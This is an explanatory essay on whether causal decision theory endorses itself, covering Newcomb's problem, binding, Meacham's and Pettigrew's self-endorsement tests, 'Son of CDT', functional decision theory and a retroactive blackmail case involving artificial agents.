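# Self-endorsement and money pumps: whether causal decision theory recommends abandoning itself

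## Causal and evidential decision theory, and the problem that divides them

Decision theory studies what an agent ought to do, given its beliefs and values. Its central rule, to choose the act with the highest expected utility, has two leading interpretations. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that an agent should choose the act that has the highest expected utility when performing it is treated as evidence about the world. The two theories agree about nearly every ordinary choice, but they disagree when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause.

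CDT is probably the more popular of the two among philosophers. Its critics argue that when an agent uses CDT to choose which decision rule to follow, CDT often recommends a different rule, and that a trader who can predict CDT's followers can get them to pay money for nothing. Both objections rely on a few shared concepts.

### Credence, utility and two ways of supposing an act

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) sets out the framework that causal and evidential decision theory share. An agent's *credence* in a possibility is her degree of confidence that it is true, and her credences obey the laws of probability. Her *utility* for a possibility is a number that measures how much she values its coming about. Her *acts* are the mutually exclusive things she could do. Most presentations add *states*, which are ways the world might be that matter to the outcome and do not depend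 on her act.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why that last condition matters with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, and that failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied, so she concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as states when studying alters the chance of each. If she is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without it, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

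Everyone accepts that verdict. The dispute is over the kind of dependence that ruined her reasoning, and a single formula brings it out. Let a *world* be a way things might be, complete in every respect the agent cares about. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w), summed over all worlds w,

where u(w) is the utility of the world w and cr(w : a) is the agent's credence in w on the supposition that she does *a*. Meacham leaves the term cr(w : a) open on purpose, because there are two ways to suppose an act and each yields a different theory.

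In EDT, the term is the ordinary conditional probability cr(w | a). To compute it, the agent discards every world in which she does not do *a* and scales up her credences in the remaining worlds until they sum to one. She would make the same adjustment if she learned that she does *a*.

CDT reads the term as the probability of w on the causal supposition that she does *a*. In an operation called *imaging*, the agent moves all the credence she gave to each world in which she does not do *a* to the nearest world in which she does, holding fixed everything her act could not influence. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) took the rational question about each act to be what would happen if one performed it, and imaging captures that question.

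The two suppositions can differ, as they do for a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too, but it has no influence on the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, which uses this example, describes several competing formulations of CDT. David Lewis, for instance, replaced imaging with a weighted average over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The formulations give the same advice wherever their background assumptions hold, and also in the problem that made the theory famous.

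### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and a reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in it if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if the predictor expected her to take both. The agent knows all this. She may *one-box*, taking the opaque box alone, or *two-box*, taking both.

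| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, and that utility is proportional to money. By the evidential sum, one-boxing is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000,

and two-boxing is worth

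0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. It would recommend one-boxing with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, since the two expected payoffs are equal at that accuracy.

Let *p* be the agent's present credence that the million is in the opaque box. Her choice cannot change the contents, so CDT uses *p* to evaluate both options. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so CDT recommends it.

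Say the agent is undecided, with a credence of 0.5 that she will one-box. She gives 0.495 to the world in which she one-boxes and the million is there, 0.005 to one-boxing with an empty box, 0.005 to two-boxing with the million there, and 0.495 to two-boxing with an empty box. If she supposes that she two-boxes and conditionalises, she discards the one-boxing worlds, and her credence in the million falls to 0.005 ÷ 0.5, or 1%. If she images instead, the 0.495 on "one-box, million there" moves to "two-box, million there", and her credence in the million stays at 50%. The causal values are then $501,000 for two-boxing and $500,000 for one-boxing.

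Those two large figures last only while she is undecided. As she becomes sure that she will two-box, she also becomes sure that the predictor foresaw it, and *p* drops to 0.01. The causal value of two-boxing is now $11,000, the same as the evidential value, and the causal value of one-boxing is $10,000. A causal decision theorist therefore knows that she will probably take home only $1,000, but she denies that she could do better, at this point, by leaving it behind.

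### Causal dominance

The reasoning behind two-boxing does not need the sums at all. It needs only the principle of causal dominance, that an act is better if it pays more in every state that the agent's choice cannot affect. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives a precise version for two acts and one proposition H, which in Newcomb's problem would be "the million is in the box". An agent should choose the second act over the first whenever three conditions hold:

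- she is certain that she has no present influence over whether H is true;
- she strictly prefers every world in which H is true and she does the second act to every world in which H is true and she does the first;
- she has the same strict preference among the worlds in which H is false.

The student's argument against studying fails the first condition, whereas the argument for two-boxing meets all three. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that evidential decision theorists also accept dominance reasoning, provided the states are independent of the acts. But they mean evidential independence, and a prediction that is right 99% of the time is not evidentially independent of the choice.

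To explain why causal independence should be enough, causal decision theorists usually redescribe the case so that the agent's lack of influence is hard to overlook. In James Joyce's retelling, which Greene quotes, a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday he deposited a million dollars in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. Your balance is already fixed, and refusing the bill will not increase it.

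Another argument, which goes back to Nozick, involves a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. Whether the box is empty or holds the million, the friend will hope that you take both boxes. You already know what this better-informed friend would advise, and it seems perverse to do the opposite just because you know less than she does. The argument also applies if the predictor is infallible, since someone who one-boxes and finds the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

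The principle is also attractive in more ordinary cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. An agent values smoking at 1 and avoiding cancer at 10, so her utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both and −10 for cancer without smoking. If her credence in cancer is 80% given that she smokes and 20% given that she does not, the evidential sum is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. EDT apparently advises her to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. CDT advises her to smoke, since she gains 1 whether or not she has the gene.

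Evidential decision theorists reply with the "tickle defence". The gene leads to smoking by causing a desire to smoke, which the agent can feel. Once she has taken that desire into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes, so EDT permits it. Ellery Eells extended this reasoning to Newcomb's problem and argued that EDT, properly applied, recommends two-boxing there too. The defence works for agents who know their own beliefs and desires and choose accordingly, but Lewis and others objected that some agents lack that self-knowledge and still need advice. Most writers still treat Newcomb's problem as a case where EDT and causal decision theory disagree.

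One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, while people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. This argument from riches is the starting point for a rival approach to decision theory. Causal dominance also has a more technical drawback. Elga proves that no theory built on the formula above can both respect causal dominance in every case and always direct an agent who is confident in some deterministic theory of physics to bet that the theory is true. His proof relies on peculiar cases in which the laws of nature and the state of the world a century ago together determine what the agent does, so it gives little guidance on whether to take one box or two.

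### Choices in sequence

Newcomb's problem involves one choice, but many arguments about CDT involve a sequence of choices, which decision theorists draw as a tree. A tree begins at a single *node*, a point where the agent has certain credences, utilities and available acts. Each act is a branch that leads either to a final outcome or to another node, where the agent chooses again, perhaps with new information.

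The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses an example from Homer, in which Ulysses has to sail past an island of sirens whose song makes sailors want to stay there for good. At the first node, he can order his crew to tie him to the mast and reach home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he reaches a second node within earshot of the sirens, where he can continue home with his dignity intact or stay on the island. Before setting out, he most prefers to hear the song unrestrained and go home, then to go home tied up, and least of all to stay on the island.

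A short-sighted (or "naïve" or "myopic") agent assumes that every path through the tree is open to him and starts along whichever looks best now. A short-sighted Ulysses sails unrestrained, intending to continue home, but at the second node he no longer wants to, and he ends up with the outcome he liked least. A foresighted or "sophisticated" agent works backwards. He predicts what he will choose at the last node, rules out the branches he will not take, and compares the rest. A foresighted Ulysses sees that sailing unrestrained means staying on the island, so he has himself tied to the mast.

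The mast is a means of *binding*, which is irrevocably committing oneself now to a later act or strategy. Meacham represents binding as an extra branch that takes the agent straight to the outcome that following some plan would have produced. Agents without such a branch can only forecast what they will do later and choose what is best now given that forecast.

Ulysses runs into trouble because what he wants changes. An agent who follows CDT can run into similar trouble even if her values stay the same. When she looks ahead, she treats her own later choice as another uncertain fact about her surroundings, a point that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. So today she can regard tomorrow's act as evidence about how tomorrow will go. When tomorrow comes, she weighs the act only by its effects, not by the evidence it carries.

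Philosophers disagree about how much a bad sequence of choices counts against the rule that produced it. Many causal decision theorists hold that expected utility ranks only options that an agent can adopt at will, right now. Nobody can adopt a whole series of future choices that way, so on this view a series is rational if each choice in it is rational when the agent makes it. Much of the literature on sequential choice uses a stricter test, under which it counts against a theory if its followers end up with a result that is certain to be worse, by their own preferences, than one they could have had.

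### Two charges against causal decision theory

Critics make two charges against CDT that are easy to confuse. One is that CDT advises people to adopt another rule. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so one can apply any decision rule to the question of which rule to use. A rule is *self-endorsing*, from a given perspective, if it ranks following itself among the best strategies to adopt. According to this charge, CDT is often not self-endorsing, even for agents whose beliefs and values are in good order.

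The other charge is that people can make CDT's followers lose money. Newcomb's problem does not establish this, because a two-boxer gains at least $1,000. If someone sold tickets to the game, a two-boxer who foresaw her own choice would pay no more than the $11,000 she expects to win. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for cases of voluntary loss, in which the agent could keep her money by declining a deal but CDT recommends that she accept it.

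A rule can be open to either charge without being open to the other. For example, always minimising one's expected wealth is usually the best strategy by that rule's own standard, but it ruins everyone who adopts it. Conversely, some other strategy might be better by a rule's own standard because it would bring in more money, even though the rule's followers never give up a dollar they could have kept.

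## What it means for a decision theory to endorse itself

Skyrms observed in 1982 that one can apply a decision rule to the choice of a rule. He had in mind an agent who will face a sequence of decision problems, which he called a "world", and he called the question of which rule to use throughout it the *world decision problem*. A rule will recommend itself for some worlds and a conflicting rule for others.

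Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives a reason for putting decision theories to this test. A decision theory is an account of how to choose means to one's ends, so it is natural to ask how good a means the theory itself is. Answering requires weighing good results in some problems against bad results in others, and decision theories differ on how to do that. To avoid begging the question against a theory, Pettigrew uses that theory's own method of weighing. He adds that passing the test proves little, because a plainly wrong theory on which every option is permissible also permits its own adoption.

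### Meacham's definition

Meacham turned Skyrms's observation into a precise definition. He takes a decision problem to consist of an agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her. A *comprehensive strategy* is a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem she might face. A *perspective* is a pair of a credence function and a utility function. To find out whether a rule is self-endorsing, one proceeds as follows:

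1. Fix a perspective.
2. Find the comprehensive strategies that a follower of the rule might carry out. There can be several, because a rule may permit more than one act when acts tie.
3. Use the rule to rank all comprehensive strategies from the chosen perspective.
4. Check whether the strategies from step 2 are among the best in the ranking from step 3. If they are, the rule is self-endorsing from that perspective.

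For CDT and EDT, the ranking in step 3 uses each theory's usual formula for expected utility, with a strategy in place of an act.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, a patient has a credence of 0.4 that she has one illness and 0.6 that she has another. The first medicine has a utility of 9 if she has the first illness and 3 if she has the second. The second medicine has utilities of 0 and 10, respectively. The expected utilities are 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 for the first medicine and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the second, so a follower of expected utility theory takes the second. If this is the only choice she will face, the best strategies from her perspective are exactly those that select the second medicine, so the theory endorses itself.

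Pettigrew proves that expected utility theory passes in the same way when the agent does not know which two-option problem she will face. The expected utility of a strategy is then the average of the expected utilities of the acts it selects, weighted by how likely each problem is. Someone who maximises expected utility selects an act with the highest expected utility in every problem, so no other strategy can have a higher average. But the proof assumes that the state of the world does not depend on which option the agent chooses, and Pettigrew leaves open whether the causal and evidential versions of the theory pass. That assumption fails when a predictor is involved, because if someone fills a box according to the strategy he expects an agent to follow, her strategy can affect the conditions under which she later chooses.

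A rule can also fail when there are no predictors. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets cautious people give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, an agent starts with the worst utility an option could give her and adds each step up to the next possible utility, multiplied by the *square* of the probability of getting at least that utility. If she is offered either 1 unit for sure or a fair coin toss that gives 3 units or nothing, she values the toss at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 and takes the sure unit.

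Now suppose that another coin toss will decide whether she receives 3 units or faces that choice. If she plans to take the sure unit, she is certain of at least 1 unit and has an even chance of 2 more, which she values at 1 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.5. If she plans to gamble, she has a 75% chance of 3 units, which she values at 0.75² × 3, or about 1.69. So before the toss she ranks gambling higher, even though she will take the sure unit if she faces the choice. In Pettigrew's calculations, which cover a much wider range of possible problems, an agent who squares probabilities would do better by her own standard if she used a somewhat lower power and was less cautious.

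Meacham's definition covers only rules that depend on current credences, current utilities and available acts, because a comprehensive strategy takes no other inputs. A rule of sticking to earlier plans also depends on the past, so it would need a different test.

### When a failure is not the rule's fault

Whatever decision rule they use, people who expect to choose badly later often have reason to wish that they would follow a different strategy. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalisation, keep their present utilities, and always follow their decision rule.

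Forgetting violates the first condition, because conditionalising never restores a possibility the agent has ruled out. Meacham describes an agent who knows that a coin landed heads and knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. Suppose the bet wins her $10 on heads and loses her $12 on tails. When the offer comes, her credence in heads will be 50%, so the bet will have an expected value of −$1, and both CDT and EDT will recommend declining. But while she still knows that the coin landed heads, she values a strategy of betting on heads at $10 more than declining.

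A change in utilities has a similar effect. Suppose someone now cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later in life. If she follows EDT or CDT throughout, she will later collect money at other people's expense. By her present values, she would do better to promote happiness for the rest of her life.

The condition about deviating from the rule is needed because of people like Meacham's drinker, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at his local bar but believes he will give in and drink if he goes. Suppose an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 5 to him, an evening at home 0, and an evening of drinking −50. Given this belief, he should stay at home. But a comprehensive strategy also specifies what he does at the bar, and strategies are ranked on the assumption that he carries them out in full. Going to the bar and not drinking is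 therefore worth 5 and ranks above staying at home.

In these cases, the rule gives each agent sensible advice at the time of each choice. A different strategy looks better only because the agent will later have worse information or different aims, or because the ranking ignores a lapse that he foresees. To endorse itself in such cases, a rule would have to require people to act on evidence they have forgotten or values they no longer hold, or to plan as if they had more self-control than they do. Failing to require any of this is not a defect. Failures of self-endorsement matter only when the agent meets all three conditions. Meacham finds such failures for both CDT and EDT. EDT fails when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

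### Four notions that are easy to confuse with self-endorsement

A theory is **self-effacing** if it recommends that people stop believing or following it. Derek Parfit argued that such theories might still be true. A theory can be self-effacing for practical reasons and still endorse itself in Meacham's sense. If a doctor makes too many mistakes when calculating expected utilities in an emergency, expected utility theory may recommend that she use a checklist instead, but perfectly maximising expected utility can still rank as the best strategy. Pettigrew sets such difficulties aside by assuming that anyone who uses a theory succeeds in choosing an option it permits.

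A decision theory can also rank another strategy above its own without recommending a switch, because the agent may have no way to adopt that strategy. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that it is uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes the prediction should do so. If she cannot bind herself, CDT can rank a one-boxing strategy above its own without recommending any action to adopt it.

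An agent is dynamically inconsistent when she prefers a particular later act in advance but rejects it when the time comes, although her values have not changed. The woman who forgets the coin toss is dynamically inconsistent because she now wants to accept tomorrow's bet but will want to decline it tomorrow. Her inconsistency comes from her memory, so it does not count against her decision rule.

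Conversely, an agent can follow a rule that fails to endorse itself without changing her mind about any act. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, and she will lose her place in Eden if she accepts infinitely many of them. She prefers to take each slice whatever she does about the others, both in advance and when it arrives. Yet she prefers any strategy of stopping after finitely many slices to taking them all, which is what she ends up doing.

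An act is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the agent is sure that she will perform it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits this notion to Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it as a kind of equilibrium in an individual's decision. Ratifiability tests one act at the moment of choice. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem passes this test, since CDT favours it however sure the agent is of what she will do. But before the prediction is made, CDT can still rank a one-boxing strategy higher.

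*Death in Damascus*, a problem due to Gibbard and Harper, is the reverse case, in which CDT endorses itself even though no act is ratifiable. A man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die if he is in the city where Death has an appointment with him. Death made the appointment weeks ago, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man would go. Once the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, he expects Death to be there, and Damascus looks better. The same happens in reverse if he is sure he will go to Damascus, so neither act is ratifiable. But suppose he ranks the strategies before Death makes the prediction, and Death predicts both choices equally well. Then going to Aleppo and going to Damascus tie for best, so CDT endorses itself from that perspective whichever city it leads him to choose.

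**Earning the most money.** An agent who follows the rule Maximin chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome. In an example of Pettigrew's, she first chooses between 1 unit for sure and a bet that gives 3 units if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She then chooses between 1 unit for sure and a bet that gives 3 units if it does *not* rain and nothing otherwise. Following Maximin, she takes the sure unit both times, for a total of 2. If she had taken both bets, she would have received 3 units whatever the weather.

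Pettigrew nevertheless shows that Maximin endorses itself if the agent does not know what problems she will face. She might meet a problem in which every option gives her the lowest possible utility, so all strategies have the same worst case, and Maximin ranks none of them above the strategy of following Maximin. A rule's standard for ranking strategies can be so undemanding that the rule endorses itself even though following it loses money.

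### From when, and in which problems

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which argues for a rival to CDT, claims that the correct theory should endorse its own use and that CDT does not. More exactly, it argues that CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but to continue using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. The timing matters because CDT holds fixed whatever a strategy cannot influence, and an agent's strategy may influence what a predictor does before the prediction but not afterwards.

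*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates this with two identical artificial agents, each of which must either cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a programmer who cares about one agent's payoff can change its code after it has been copied. Her change will not affect the copy, so if *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, making her agent cooperate is worth 2*p* and making it defect is worth 2*p* + 1. CDT therefore recommends making it defect. But if she writes the code before the copying, her decision settles what both agents do. Cooperation is then worth 2 and defection is worth 1, so CDT recommends a program that cooperates. When that program later runs, it cooperates even though CDT would recommend defecting at that point.

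In some versions of Newcomb's problem, CDT does not favour one-boxing at any point in the agent's life. Meacham describes a predictor who predicts the agent's choice before she is born. Nothing she does can influence the prediction, so CDT always ranks two-boxing strategies above one-boxing strategies. It does not advise her to become a one-boxer, even if she expects one-boxers to end up richer.

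Her credences matter as well as the date. If she expects only choices in which her acts neither influence the relevant states nor provide evidence about them, CDT agrees with the version of expected utility theory that Pettigrew's proof covers. In Newcomb's problem, the answer may depend on who she thinks she is. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider an agent who thinks she might be a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in the box.

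Suppose she cares about the real person's winnings, and let *q* be her credence that she is the simulation. By one-boxing she gains *q* × $1,000,000 in expectation and gives up (1 − *q*) × $1,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing once *q* exceeds 1 in 1,001. An agent who is sure she is not a simulation doesn't have this reason to one-box, even if the problem is otherwise the same. Cooper and colleagues study more general versions of this approach and prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT permits include the one that was best in advance.

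## Why causal decision theory advises adopting another rule

CDT's advice about strategies depends on what the agent can still influence. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday, fill the opaque box or leave it empty that evening, and offer her the boxes on Wednesday. The predictor is 99% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent's utility is proportional to money, and she is sure that she is not a simulation. On Monday she can also bind herself to one-boxing.

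### The value of binding on Monday

The predictor has not examined her yet, so what she does on Monday can affect what goes into the box. If she binds herself, the predictor will probably foresee one-boxing, and binding is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If she does not, she will still be following CDT on Wednesday and will take both boxes. On Monday she treats that later choice like any other uncertain fact, so staying unbound is worth

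0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

CDT would have her pay up to the difference, $979,000, to be bound.

EDT gives the same two figures for the acts themselves on Wednesday, when the 99% measures how strongly her act indicates what is in the box. CDT takes the 99% into account on Monday because it then measures how strongly her commitment affects what will be in the box.

The predictor does not need to be nearly this good. If the predictor's accuracy is *r*, binding is worth *r* × $1,000,000, and staying unbound is worth

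(1 − *r*) × $1,001,000 + *r* × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − *r* × $1,000,000.

Binding is worth more when *r* × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, that is, when *r* is above 0.5005. Each additional percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to its value, so she should pay up to $199,000 to bind herself even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. If the predictor tosses a fair coin, binding would cost her the $1,000 in the transparent box.

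Binding means giving up $1,000 on Wednesday, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability of getting the million by more than 0.001. A predictor's good track record does not guarantee such an increase. The predictor might be right 99% of the time by studying people's school records, which the agent cannot change on Monday. Binding would then leave the probability of the million unchanged, and CDT would advise against it.

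She could bind herself without giving up CDT. Suppose she signs an enforceable contract on Monday to give away $2,000 if she takes both boxes. On Wednesday, two-boxing will be worth $1,000 less than one-boxing whatever the opaque box contains, so CDT will recommend one-boxing. But a contract like this covers only one problem. An agent who expects to meet many predictors has a reason to change her decision rule itself, if she can.

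In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz gives a causal decision theorist's account of binding. If an agent commits herself on Monday to one-boxing on Wednesday, then on Wednesday she acts as an automaton, carrying out the plan without deciding anything. Schwarz can therefore accept that a rational agent might end up one-boxing while denying that anyone can rationally decide to one-box.

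### The value of release on Wednesday

Suppose the agent binds herself, the predictor examines her, and on Wednesday morning someone unexpectedly offers to release her from the commitment. She is now 99% confident that the million is in the opaque box. If she remains bound, she expects $990,000. If she is free to take both boxes, she expects $991,000, because nothing she does now can empty the opaque box. CDT would therefore have her pay up to $1,000 for her release, whatever her credence that the million is there.

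The offer of release has to be a surprise. If the predictor could tell on Tuesday that she would buy her release, it would expect her to take both boxes, and the commitment would be worth no more than staying unbound. So on Monday she should look for a commitment she cannot buy her way out of, even though she will want a way out on Wednesday. This is dynamic inconsistency, because her preference about being bound changes while she values money in the same way throughout. It is not yet a money pump, because her first payment buys a large expected gain.

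The same reversal occurs in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein describe between an artificial agent and its copy, if the agent can modify itself both before and after it is copied. CDT recommends that the agent turn itself into a cooperator before it is copied but not afterward.

In Soares and Fallenstein's terminology, the agent's "optimization target" has drifted. An optimization target is a set of preferences and a method of working out what would happen if one acted in a certain way. The agent's preferences have stayed the same, but under CDT it now works out the effects of its acts from a later starting point, and those effects no longer include the copy's behaviour.

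### The rule that CDT would adopt

An agent who can foresee this drift has a reason to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein work out which decision rule CDT would recommend to an agent who could adopt any rule at some time *t*. The rule is to treat each later choice as part of a policy adopted at *t*, and to do what would have been best according to a causal supposition made at *t*. The agent counts everything the policy could influence from *t* on and holds everything else fixed.

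For Newcomb's problem, the rule comes to this:

- If the prediction rests on data about the agent that the predictor gathered after *t*, take one box.
- If the prediction rests on data from before *t*, take both.

What the rule recommends depends on when the predictor collected its data. Suppose the agent adopts the rule on Monday, and a predictor who scanned her brain on Sunday waits until Friday to make a prediction and fill the box. Adopting the rule on Monday cannot change Sunday's scan, so under the rule she takes both boxes.

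In mixed cases, the advice depends on how much the policy changes the probability of the million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor will discard Sunday's scan and examine her again on Tuesday with 99% accuracy. A one-boxing policy then raises the probability of the million by 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.098. This is far above 0.001, so she should take one box.

Some writers call this rule "Son of CDT", after an imagined agent who follows CDT and writes the code for a successor. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes the moment when the parent produces the code as having "magical significance" for the successor. Any agents the successor writes inherit the same moment. An agent who still follows CDT has no fixed cut-off. If she chose a rule on Wednesday, the cut-off would be Wednesday, and she would value a rule with Monday's cut-off at $1,000 less for a prediction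 based on Tuesday's data.

This description of the rule assumes that predictors respond only to what an agent will do in the problem she will actually face. Schwarz invents a case, *Newcomb's Revenge*, in which they do not. The boxes look the same as before, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if the agent *would* take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Someone disposed to one-box in the original problem then gets $1,000, while someone disposed to two-box gets $1,001,000.

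If the predictor and the demon are both infallible, a one-boxing disposition gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the new one. An agent who thought she was equally likely to face either problem would expect to do $500 worse as a one-boxer. Schwarz uses the case against the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that people should bind themselves to one-boxing even if they have no reason to expect Newcomb's problem. Schwarz argues that, without more information about the world, nobody can say which disposition pays better.

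One reader replied to Schwarz that the two problems are not equally common. People often decide whether to trust others by judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, but they rarely meet anyone like the demon. Schwarz answered that Newcomb-like cases look common only if one assumes that people care about nothing but money or pleasure. Most people also care about integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with, which changes the payoffs. This dispute is about how often agents meet each kind of predictor, so it does not affect the Monday calculation, where the agent knows exactly what is coming.

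### Why the rule is neither EDT nor functional decision theory

Someone who sees a former two-boxer take one box might think that she has converted to EDT or to functional decision theory. Functional decision theory recommends choosing as though one controlled the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is carried out. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses a diagram of Newcomb's problem to explain how functional decision theory and its relatives differ from CDT. The predictor studies the agent's mind at 7 a.m., and the agent chooses at 8 a.m. To evaluate an act, CDT changes only the choice at 8 a.m. and traces what follows. Functional decision theory changes the output of the agent's decision procedure, which determines both the choice and the prediction.

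What the rule that CDT advises adopting recommends depends on when the agent adopts it. If she adopts it at 6:30 a.m., before the predictor studies her at 7, a one-boxing policy affects the prediction, so the rule recommends one-boxing. If she adopts it at 7:30, her policy can no longer affect the prediction, and the rule agrees with CDT.

The following table compares what the four rules recommend, assuming the agent adopts the new rule on Monday. In the third row, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million only if the agent is likely to leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million. In the last row, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking.

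| | CDT | EDT | Functional decision theory | Rule CDT adopts on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from Tuesday's data | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Prediction from Sunday's data | Two boxes | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Transparent boxes, Tuesday's data, million in view | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking and the gene | Smoke | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke | Smoke |

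EDT recommends one-boxing when the prediction rests on Sunday's data, because one-boxing is good evidence of the million however old the data are. If the agent can already see the million, one-boxing gives her no further good news, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The adopted rule recommends the opposite in each case. With Sunday's data, it recommends taking both boxes, because evidence about Sunday doesn't count under a rule adopted on Monday, which could not affect Sunday's events. When the million is visible, it recommends leaving the $1,000, because the predictor supplied the million in response to her policy of leaving it.

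Functional decision theory differs from the adopted rule only in the second row, where it one-boxes. It does so assuming that the predictor has worked out what the agent's present procedure would choose, whether before or after Monday.

### The dispute over the cut-off

Critics find the cut-off arbitrary. Imagine twin sisters who have always followed CDT. One adopts a new rule on Monday, and the other on Wednesday morning. The predictor examines both on Tuesday and offers each the same pair of boxes on Wednesday afternoon. The first sister takes one box and the second takes both, even though they face the same stakes and the predictor used the same method on each.

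The critics' complaint is stronger if the predictor can foresee the change of rule. Suppose someone who scans the sisters on Sunday can work out that one of them will adopt a new rule on Monday, and exactly what it will be. The new rule still has her take both boxes, because adopting it did not cause anything on Sunday. A commenter on *can you control the past*, an essay about such cases, concludes that a CDT agent cannot repair itself because it was "born with too dumb of a prior for even self-modification to save ...".

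A causal decision theorist thinks the cut-off is in the right place. The first sister's decision on Monday could change what the predictor put in the box, but the second sister's decision on Wednesday could not, so the theory advised them differently. This difference is not arbitrary to someone who already agrees that only effects matter. The critics' argument therefore depends on the claim that an agent should take account of a reliable prediction even if she cannot influence it, which is what the two sides already disagreed about in Newcomb's problem.

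The first sister's position on Wednesday is harder for the defender to explain. She turns down $1,000, and no effect of doing so can justify it. Schwarz answers that she is not making a decision at all. That is plausible if she has turned herself into an automaton, but less so if she deliberates with her new rule and acts on the result. Whether any of this counts against CDT is a separate question.

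### Retroactive blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the adopted rule does badly even by the standard of avoiding large and predictable losses. They begin with a simpler kind of blackmail. A researcher who can predict artificial agents from their source code has built a virus that would cost both the researcher and a wealthy agent $150 million. Once it is deployed, the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will deploy the virus only after becoming confident that the agent will pay.

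Once the virus is in place, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and goes ahead. But if the agent can change its rule before the researcher obtains its code, CDT recommends becoming an agent that refuses to pay. The researcher will then see this in the code and leave the agent alone, so the adopted rule works well in this case.

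In the retroactive version, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent knows this and can modify itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows the agent can do this and uses the original code to predict whether it will.

Let *b* be the agent's credence that the researcher will deploy the virus. The researcher's decision depends on what the copied code does, and nothing the agent does now can affect that copy. CDT therefore uses the same *b* for both options. The expected loss is *b* × $150 million if the agent modifies itself to refuse and *b* × $100 million if it does not. For any *b* above zero, CDT recommends that the agent not modify itself. The researcher foresees this, and the agent loses $100 million.

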